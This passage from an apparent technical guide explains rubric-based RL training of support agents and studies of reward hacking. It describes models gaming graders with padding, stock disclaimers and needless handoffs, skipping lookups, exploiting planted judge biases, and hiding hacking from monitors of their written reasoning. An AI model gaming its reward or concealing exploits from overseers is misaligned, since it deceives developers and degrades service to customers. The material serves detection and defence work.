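| Final formula without rule penalty | 0.65 + 0.20 = 0.85 | 0.70 + 0.14 = 0.84 |
| Final formula | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | 0.84 × 0.7 = 0.59 |

Reply B scores higher under the original formula. The rule penalty alone reverses that result, while replacing the harmonic mean only brings the two scores about level. The replacement's advantage is clearer when coverage is low. With $c=0.2$, raising precision from 0.5 to 1 adds just 0.05 to the harmonic mean but 0.22 to its replacement. For a truthful reply that conveys none of the operator's claims, the harmonic mean is zero and the replacement is 0.3.

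### What each term contributed

Stoianov and colleagues trained an agent with each version of the reward and tested it on the 500 benchmark conversations. From the retrieval row down, each row changes the reward in the row above:

| Reward | Text answers flagged | Outcomes that met the customer's need | Answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
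| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Harmonic mean of both | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Retrieval credit added | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Single rule score added | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| Harmonic mean replaced | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Ten checks and need penalty replace rule score | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| Trajectory factor added (final) | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding coverage alone produced more flagged answers than no training, because the reward did not penalize unsupported claims. Using all the operator's claims as the target, including unverified ones, raised the flag rate further, to 82.4%. Rewarding precision alone cut the flag rate sharply but encouraged evasive replies, since the easiest way to avoid a false claim is to say less.

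The single rule score lowered the flag rate by almost ten points. Part of that drop was unsurprising because the reward now covered broken rules, which the benchmark judge also flags.

Stoianov and colleagues added the retrieval credit because early agents had almost stopped opening the knowledge base and were answering from memory. With a coefficient of 0.2, the credit reduced the flag rate from 32.5% to 26.7%, but with 0.4 the rate was 30.7%. They suggest that the larger credit let replies reach the maximum reward too easily. If the agent opens every relevant section and precision and coverage are equal, a reply reaches the maximum when both are 0.83 with the smaller coefficient, but when both are 0.71 with the larger one. Improving accuracy beyond that point doesn't increase the reward.

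The final formula still has this problem to a lesser extent. With full coverage and retrieval, the part before the penalties is $1.2p$, which reaches 1 when $p$ is about 0.83. Because the total is capped at 1, a reply with one unsupported claim in six can score as well as a perfect one. Dividing by 1.2 instead of capping the total would keep the incentive to remove unsupported claims, but nobody has tested that change on this agent.

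Better search results would probably not reduce the remaining errors much. On 207 conversations that needed the knowledge base, the researchers gave the final agent the correct passages in place of its own search results. The flag rate fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%.

### Choosing the training conversations

An agent can learn to look things up from the retrieval credit only if enough conversations require a search. From a pool of 10,000, Stoianov and colleagues kept all 2,135 conversations in which a verified claim depended on a document the agent had to find. They added 2,135 randomly chosen conversations that needed no search, so that the agent wouldn't learn to search every time.

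Training ran for 40 steps. Each step used 256 conversations with eight attempts at each, for a total of 81,920 attempts. The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They did not penalize the trained model for drifting from the original.

To decide how strongly to reinforce attempt $j$ at conversation $x$, they subtracted the average reward of the $N$ attempts at that conversation:

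$$A_{xj} = R_{xj} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_{xk}$$

After subtracting the group's mean score, they did not divide by its standard deviation. Two attempts that score 0.84 and 0.86 therefore get −0.01 and +0.01, while two that score 0.2 and 1.0 get −0.4 and +0.4.

In Liu and colleagues' tool-use experiment, leaving out the division didn't improve on standard GRPO, and the model failed to learn the required format. But their reward was a sum that included a yes-or-no format score, while the bank's reward varies continuously and multiplies several terms. Normalizing those terms separately and adding them would again let coverage make up for broken rules.

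### Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or both?

The bank's final agent went straight from the untrained model to GRPO. Stoianov and colleagues also tried GRPO after supervised fine-tuning on the filtered teacher trajectories, with the same reward:

| | Text answers flagged | Outcomes that met the customer's need | Answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9.4% | 74.2% | 77.0% |
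| GRPO | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The model trained with GRPO alone gave unflagged text answers in about 81% of all conversations, compared with 52% for SFT and 70% for the combination. Stoianov and colleagues suspect that the model learned when to answer from the teacher during SFT, and that GRPO only partly changed this.

The two methods also produced different mixes of errors. The judge found information that wasn't in the agent's evidence in 6.0% of the SFT agent's text answers but only 0.8% of the GRPO agent's. The share of answers that distorted the evidence fell much less, from 10.2% to 8.0%. In the researchers' example, an SFT agent might invent an eight-day deadline for a bonus, while a GRPO agent might find a rule that a status updates within 96 hours and tell the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours.

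The team had used the same 500 conversations to choose among rewards, so the results could have been too optimistic. On the later sample of 500, the GRPO agent's flag rate was 7.1% and the SFT agent's was 11.2%. The GRPO agent still answered more often (85.4% against 57.4%) and met the customer's need less often (69.3% against 77.2%), so the trade-off also appeared in new conversations.

SFT is enough when a teacher performs about as well as the company needs and developers can remove its worst mistakes. The bank's SFT agent met its live quality threshold, and training it required no reward formula. SFT is also a sensible first choice for categories and routes, because corrected records supply the right output. GRPO makes more sense when the teacher makes too many errors or the trained agent declines too often, provided developers have calibrated the judges that supply the reward.

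## How training exploits the grader

Calibration tests a judge on existing answers. Training then produces new answers and favors those that score well, including those that score well by mistake. This can happen when the judge credits an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, or when the rubric omits something important.

Two replies to the payroll ticket show the difference, using the 25-point rubric from earlier. The first is vague:

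> The other amount on your card is only temporary and should clear up soon. We're looking into your login problem.

This reply deserves eight points, for not promising a refund and not guessing who typed the passwords. A careless judge might also give it five points for identifying the hold, three for the date and five for passing on the lock. Its score would then rise from 0.32 to 0.84, the same score as Reply A, which is clear and factual.

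The second reply meets all seven criteria, then adds six paragraphs about how card holds work, one of which wrongly says that paying by debit card prevents holds. A better judge would correct the first reply's score, but even a perfect one would give the second reply full marks, because no criterion covers its length or the false statement.

### Measuring undeserved credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two problems separately at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another with a strong judge, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, not used in training, graded the results. On the original model's answers, the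 weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the training judge and the panel graded answers to the same 300 test prompts. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}}$$

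Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{ik}$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous check, and $J_{ik}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Otherwise, each is 0.

Suppose the training judge newly credits a payroll reply for giving the date (3 points), passing on the lock (5), asking the question (3) and mentioning Friday (1). All three panel members reject the credit for the date, and two reject the credit for the lock. The rate counts only points that all three reject, so it is 3/12, or 25%. If it counted points that a majority reject, it would be 8/12, or 67%.

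| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise simply because real improvements run out, which leaves the judge's errors as a larger share of the new credit. But the model trained with the weak judge also later got worse on an outside test, HealthBench. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept rising. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.6%. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in exploitation with the weak judge.

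The strong judge's rates are harder to interpret. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, this judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this uncertainty by planting biases in a judge, so they know in advance which credit is undeserved.

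### Three errors that judges keep making

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and classify the judge's error in each of 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

| Error | Share | Example from the payroll ticket |
|---|---|---|
| The reply meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion is "explains the hold and says when it lapses", but the reply gives no date |
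| The judge infers something that the reply doesn't state | 34.6% | "The amount is temporary" gets credit for identifying a hold |
| The reply is on the right topic but not specific enough | 29.4% | "We're looking into your login problem" gets credit for passing the lock to a person who can lift it |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Developers should therefore write criteria with these errors in mind, whichever judge they use. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the first type, and naming the exact fact or action should reduce the third.

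Limiting what the judge is given may reduce the second kind. When Yu and colleagues gave their grader the image for a question, it wrongly credited 14.1% of the responses that never stated a final answer, compared with 11.5% when they gave it only text. They suspect that the grader inferred the answer from the image and credited the response with it. A support judge with access to the account records could similarly read "Sunday" into a reply that says only "soon". Checking dates and amounts in code, as described earlier, reduces this risk.

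### When the rubric is incomplete

To study gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel compare the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained by the strong judge, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

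Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Even without the rubric, the panel had instructions to rate concision and relevance, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Those instructions probably account for part of its preference for the original model, and no clinicians checked the comparison. But the fall in factual correctness reflects more than a preference about style.

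Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics required too much content and penalized too few faults. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria about errors or unwanted content it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

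Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (correlation 0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (correlation −0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims.

In the payroll rubric, presence criteria account for 17 of the 25 points, or 68%. That is a better balance, but the other eight points cover only two specific faults.

This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each training setup only once. The HealthBench result doesn't support their explanation, even though HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on errors and unwanted content, and the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on its prompts. The balance can't have caused the smaller fall, because the model didn't train on those rubrics and the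 panel gave its ratings without seeing them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine over three training runs, but attributed it to the weighted sum. As described earlier, grouping the same criteria recovered a third of the score lost on the separate physician-written criteria. Other changes had almost no effect on that score, which was 26.0 with the ordinary sum, 27.1 when answers were made 42% shorter, and 25.3 when the weights were changed.

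Both explanations could be right. Grouping makes it harder to compensate for a missed criterion, but it can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. The reversal also depends on the subject. When two judges in the same study compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the trained model in writing and, less clearly, in dialogue.

### Stronger judges and criteria for faults

A stronger judge is the remedy with the clearest support. Mahmoud and colleagues found that overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, compared with about 1 point and 0.31 points with the strong judge. Even in science, though, the trained model's answer beat the original model's in only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

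The strong judge cost much more to run than GPT-4o mini, but newer small models come closer to its accuracy. GPT-5 mini agreed with the panel on about 91% of criteria, nearly as often as GPT-OSS-120B. Support teams now have little reason to train with a judge as weak as GPT-4o mini.

Adding criteria for faults has less support. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, each group of criteria includes a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Removing these clauses lowered the physician score from 36.8 to 34.5, but that may be chance, since scores typically varied by one to three points between runs. A model had written the clauses before training began. Similarly, in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a model had guessed the pitfalls, and they made no difference.

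Stoianov and colleagues saw much more improvement when they added the ten checks based on complaints about real answers, though the new need penalty may explain part of the improvement. Still, criteria for faults probably work best when they describe faults the model actually makes.

### Updating the rubric during training

The model's faults change as it learns, so a rubric can go out of date during training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes that a fixed rubric may be too strict for an untrained model and too easy for a trained one. A rubric that most answers already meet also encourages shortcuts. The paper instead trains a second model to write the rubrics, updating it alongside the first. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the rubric writer only when scores have stayed close together for some time, because updates on a fixed schedule can come too early or too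 late.

*HarnessRL* (2026) traces one chemistry question in detail. By step 130, the answers had reached the maximum reward of 100, but their independently measured quality was only 58.1. The system then merged, deleted and restored rubric criteria, and at times showed the model feedback on its answers. By step 260, the reward had fallen to 32.8 because the rubric had become harder, while quality had risen to 61.0. This single example with a small gain illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works in general.

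When the rubric changes during training, developers can no longer tell from the reward whether the model is improving, so they need a separate test that stays fixed. *AMARIS* (2026) limits the changes by keeping one set of criteria constant and revising another. It merges overlapping criteria, caps the total reward, and discourages drastic changes while training is going well. A support team could put the service rules in the fixed set and criteria from recent complaints in the revised set.

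### Hiding some of the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric as written but ignores a random part of it at each training step, typically 30% or 50% of the criteria. All the answers sampled for a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Tests always use the full rubric.

Randomly leaving out grading criteria doesn't change, on average, which answers training favors. It mainly adds noise to the scores, especially for answers that lead because of a single criterion. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion gets no credit when that criterion is missing, while an answer that is better in many ways usually stays ahead. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

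They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the models' answers to separate benchmarks. These are its scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

| | No dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best score | 67.5 | 69.8 |
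| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Stopping the run without dropout at its best score would have given a better model than training to the end with dropout, so dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when the score has peaked.

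The medical gains may also be due to chance. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2 with 50% dropout and 23.2 without it, but a second run with dropout scored 23.1. Nearly all the other results come from single runs. The seven-point science gain is more convincing.

Near-duplicate criteria make randomly dropping criteria less effective. If two criteria both forbid refund promises, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes both only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised scores from the stronger judge by 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three model sizes. The largest gain, for the medical 4-billion-parameter model, is doubtful because in an earlier pair of runs, dropping similar criteria together scored lower (25.1) than dropping criteria separately (26.2).

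Support rubrics may be too short for this method. The medical training rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, while the payroll rubric has seven. Suppose one step drops both criteria about the hold and the one that bans refund promises. Reply A then scores 8/12, and Reply B, which promises a refund, scores 9/12. Only one of the 35 ways to drop three criteria gives this result, but a refund promise loses no points whenever the ban is dropped. A support team could exempt service rules from dropout, an option that Yang and colleagues mention but did not test.

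### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that looks for gaps in a rubric before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. A verifier checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms the defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

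For the payroll ticket, an attacker could take a reply with full marks and add, "Your payroll will go out on Friday either way." Nothing in the records supports this, but the rubric doesn't forbid it. The repair might be to add the criterion "makes no claim about payroll that the records don't support".

In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 77.1% of cases on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt. The best competing method, at 74.0%, came from *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That method builds rubrics by comparing excellent answers with very good ones, on the theory that training goes wrong when the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

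Having the attacker write out a deliberately bad answer was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. The finished rubrics had hardly more criteria than the originals, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

The researchers then trained three small models with several kinds of rubric, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Many of the leads were small, such as 72.1 against 71.6 for *Chasing the Tail* on one benchmark. With Qwen2.5-7B, RubricArmor had a slightly lower raw win rate on another benchmark (39.6% against 40.0%) but a higher one after adjusting for length (33.6% against 31.9%). This suggests that its gains depended less on padding, but it is only indirect evidence against reward hacking, because a model that doesn't pad its answers can still exploit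 another gap in the grading.

A support team can try the same idea without software. Experienced staff could spend an hour writing bad replies that get full marks, then revise the rubric until those replies fail and good replies still pass.

### What to expect in support work

Researchers have observed some likely exploits in customer support and others only in other fields:

| Exploit | In a payroll reply | Observed? |
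|---|---|---|
| Answering without looking anything up | Describes a typical hold without opening the account | Yes, in support: early versions of the bank's agent almost stopped opening the knowledge base |
| Padding | Adds six paragraphs about card holds | Yes, in medicine: answers nearly tripled in length |
| Stock disclaimers | "Processing times may vary. Please contact your card issuer." | Yes, in medicine: the share of disclaimer criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4% |
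| Needless handoffs | Passes on the ticket without reading the records | Not directly: models in other fields have learned to abstain on almost every question |

The disclaimer figure includes only disclaimers that the rubric required, so some of them were probably useful. A support rubric should require a disclaimer only on tickets where the customer needs one.

Padding could also raise a score for factual precision. Suppose a reply in the bank's system makes three claims and the evidence supports two, so its precision is 0.67. Adding three true but unnecessary claims raises precision to 0.83, although the unsupported claim remains. With full coverage and retrieval, and no penalties, the reward under the bank's formula would rise from 0.8 to 1. The formula's length penalty starts only at 5,000 tokens, so a few extra sentences wouldn't trigger it. Developers could measure the number of unsupported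 claims as well as their share, or give credit only for claims that help answer the customer's question.

If the reward doesn't include the bank's rule against unjustified handoffs, the team should have experts check a sample of handoffs, because a judge will find little to mark down in a polite handoff that makes no factual claims.

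## Monitoring a training run

Developers can't tell from the training reward whether a model is exploiting its grader, because successful exploits raise the reward too. They need other measurements, taken at regular checkpoints on the same held-out tickets:

| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Each component of the reward | Judged scores keep rising after exact checks have stalled |
| A second judge's score for the same replies | It levels off or falls while the training judge's score rises |
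| Reply length | It grows without a matching rise in the second judge's score |
| Mix of answers, questions, handoffs and exits | One outcome keeps growing although the tickets are the same |
| Tool use | The agent opens fewer records or documents |
| Sampled transcripts | A person notices a phrase or habit that early replies lacked |

The second judge should come from a different model family than the training judge, and its instructions should stay fixed for the whole run. Tool use is on the list because early versions of the bank's agent almost stopped opening the knowledge base.

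A person should read some randomly chosen replies, some of the highest-scoring ones, and some of those the two judges disagree on most. Random replies alone are not enough because they can miss rare exploits. Someone who reads 30 random replies has a 96% chance of seeing an exploit that appears in 10% of replies, but only a 45% chance of seeing one that appears in 2%.

### A run that goes wrong after step 100

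Suppose a company trains a model on tickets like the payroll one. The reward is the average of a program's check on the route and a judge's score for the reply. These invented figures come from 300 held-out tickets:

| | Step 0 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Route matches the record | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
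| Reply score, training judge | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Reply score, second judge | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Words per reply | 70 | 78 | 85 | 120 | 165 |
| Handoffs | 12% | 12% | 13% | 19% | 27% |
| Tickets where the agent opened the account | 94% | 95% | 93% | 78% | 55% |

The reward rises at every checkpoint, but after step 100 the whole increase comes from the training judge's score for replies. The two judges' scores differ by 0.05 at step 100 and by 0.32 at step 200. By then the agent opens the account for barely half of the tickets and hands off twice as many as at the start, so it is probably handing off tickets without reading the records.

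Some of these changes could be harmless on their own. Longer replies might explain the hold better, and extra handoffs might mean the model has learned it can't lift locks. Small gaps between the judges' scores can also be noise. If the gap typically varies by 0.2 from ticket to ticket, the margin of error on its average is about 0.02.

A reasonable alarm therefore goes off when the judges move clearly further apart at two checkpoints in a row and at least one measure of behavior changes at the same time. In this run, that would happen at step 200. Waiting for the second checkpoint delays the alarm by 50 training steps, but the team still has the model saved at step 100.

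### Which flaw will the model find first?

Developers can also count specific exploits, if they know which ones to expect. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that training can reinforce an exploit only if the model produces it and the judge rewards it. They multiply the two rates to get the exploit's exposure, which is the number of times per training step that the judge can be expected to reward it:

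$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of replies per step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting model's replies that contain the exploit, and FPR (false-positive rate) is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 replies per step, a support team might find the following:

| Exploit | Share of replies | Judge wrongly accepts | Exposure |
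|---|---|---|---|
| Vague reply about a "temporary" amount | 4% | 50% | 5.1 |
| Stock disclaimer instead of a date | 20% | 5% | 2.6 |
| "Your issue is now resolved" | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |

The judge is worst at catching the third exploit, and the model uses the second most often, but the first has the highest exposure.

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems, with judges that compared a small model's answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept meaningless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The untrained model almost never wrote these, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data containing 14 such patterns at different rates. The model then exploited at least one pattern in 12 of 36 GRPO runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the pattern that the judge most often accepted would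 have identified the first exploited pattern in six of these runs, and choosing the model's most frequent pattern would have identified it in two.

For six more runs, Lyu and colleagues limited the fine-tuning data to two patterns, chosen so that one was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. They recorded their predictions before training, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs.

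In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. If seven honest attempts in a group fail and the judge accepts one fake, the fake is the only answer training reinforces. A support team should therefore log warning signs separately for the tickets its model handles worst.

Exposure has not been tested on rubrics. The mathematics judges accepted or rejected whole answers, but a rubric judge can wrongly award anything from one point to full marks. A support team would therefore probably have to weight each exploit by the points it gains. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another exploit, which the judge accepted more often, later overtook the first.

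### How soon does hacking start?

Wang and colleagues could tell when hacking began because they had planted the judge's bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades each answer normally, and the other adds 0.5 to the score if the answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The model trains on the total, while the researchers track the normal score. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and planted one of four biases in each run.

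Hacking starts, by their definition, when the total exceeds the normal score by a set average amount and a set share of the top-scoring answers contain the feature. An average excess of 0.10, for example, means that about 20% of answers have the feature. Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result:

| Feature that the judge favored | Task | Hacking started at step | Odds ratio | Detection agent's estimate |
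|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing remarks | Health | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| "Feel free" closing phrases | Health | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| "Empower" and related words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

In the other two runs, the model never exploited the bias, which favored warm remarks in the instruction task and a fixed format in health answers. Both features may have been too rare for the model to discover.

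The odds ratio compares the odds of the feature appearing in good answers with the odds of it appearing in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones had the feature, the odds ratio would be (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9) = 2.25. Within each task, hacking started earlier when the odds ratio was higher. This pattern rests on three runs per task, though it also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. None of the features was much more common in good answers than in poor ones, but self-praise was clearly more common in poor answers, so training on the normal score initially worked against it.

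Good support replies often end with a warm remark, so a model could quickly learn to exploit a judge that favors them. For other biases, the absence of hacking early in a run is weak evidence that the model won't exploit them later, since four of the six runs showed no hacking in the first 100 steps.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. Saving a checkpoint every 25 steps, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, would give a team several chances to notice the increase. But the amount of training in a step can vary widely between runs. The bank's run sampled 2,048 attempts per step and lasted only 40 steps, so a check every five steps would suit it better.

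A general benchmark may not show the damage. After training on instructions with the self-praise bias, the model scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after the same training without it. But on ArenaHard, the benchmark of open-ended requests, the biased run scored slightly higher (10.5 against 8.5). The fixed test should therefore consist of tickets like the company's own.

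### Finding the start in the logs

The last column of the table comes from an agent that Wang and colleagues built to read training logs. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the normal scores or any information about the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it appears at several checkpoints, and searches more closely where the count rises.

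The agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus, was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the three-part format, which spread so gradually that its measured start ranged from step 301 to step 443 across the 12 threshold combinations. The agent's estimate of 383 is within that range. The same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps, so the specialized search procedure seems to have helped. The specialized agent cost about five cents per run.

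All six runs contained hacking, so the test can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it. The agent was better at identifying when the hacking started than at describing its cause. When the hack was adding warm closing remarks, the agent reported padding with "meta-commentary". Developers still have to read the answers themselves before they change the judge.

A team can follow the same procedure by hand. If late payroll replies often mention a "temporary amount" without calling it a hold, someone can count that phrase at every fourth checkpoint, find where it becomes common, and then check the steps in between. Looking only at the first and last checkpoints is not enough. In an exploratory trial, an agent that looked only at those two put the start of the "empower" hacking at step 631 instead of 116.

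### When to stop, without a second judge

Grading every checkpoint with a strong second judge can be expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. It measures how much less likely the model is to produce its rubric-guided answers when the rubric is removed from its prompt.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the model's instructions and sampled 10 answers to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculated how probable the model finds each answer with and without the rubric:

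$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of test prompts, $K$ is the number of answers per prompt, and $o_{ij}$ is answer $j$ to prompt $i$. The two $\ell$ terms are the answer's average log-probability per token, without the rubric ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$) and with it ($\ell^{\text{cond}}$). Suppose a payroll reply averages −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it. The gap is −0.4, so each token is on average about two-thirds as likely without the rubric ($e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$). As the model learns to write such replies without the rubric, the gap moves toward zero.

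In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the score from the panel of three strong judges was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so when they peak is better evidence. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's best score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so when that judge was weak, its score never indicated that training should stop.

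With the weak medical judge and models of three sizes, stopping when the gap peaked gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best. Stopping when the training judge's score peaked gave a panel score 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, which is still a small loss by this measure.

Mahmoud and colleagues also checked that the gap wasn't closing because the rubric-guided answers were getting worse. In the two weak-judge runs, the panel's scores for those answers stayed high and stable. Even the untrained model, when shown the rubric, scored higher than the trained model ever did without it.

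Developers can't detect a fault in the rubric itself by tracking the gap. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it graded without the rubric. Developers should therefore also have a judge or an expert compare new replies with the original model's at some checkpoints, without using the rubric.

Another problem is that support rubrics can contain facts from the customer's account. The payroll rubric states that the second item is a hold, so a model shown the rubric can write this without opening the account. If the prompt contains neither the rubric nor the account records, even a well-trained model should assign that reply a low probability. A team that uses this measure should include the same account records in the prompt both with and without the rubric.

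### Reading the model's reasoning

If a model reasons in writing before it answers, developers can search the reasoning for signs of hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tracked how often the reasoning in its coding experiments mentioned hacking-related terms, alongside the rate of hacking itself. A support model might write in its reasoning that any mention of timing will satisfy the grader, which is easier to recognize as hacking than the vague reply that follows.

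Written reasoning becomes less reliable as evidence if training acts on it directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that the company analyzed to estimate this effect. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

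If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. A developer who counted only the terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the first run's drop in mentions, but this is a single small comparison.

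According to a report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google monitors reasoning but avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Reasoning can reach the grader by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning traces to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A support team can check for this by saving the exact text its judge receives and searching it for pieces of the model's reasoning.

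Even if training puts no pressure on a model's reasoning, the reasoning may not mention an exploit. Wang and colleagues tested a simple monitor that read the reasoning and answers at 16 checkpoints, judging each checkpoint separately. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, including both runs where the judge favored certain closing remarks. A model can gradually start ending its replies with "feel free to ask" without ever reasoning about the judge, and no single reply that ends this way looks suspicious. Developers should investigate any open mention of hacking, but they shouldn't relax the other checks because the reasoning shows no sign of it.

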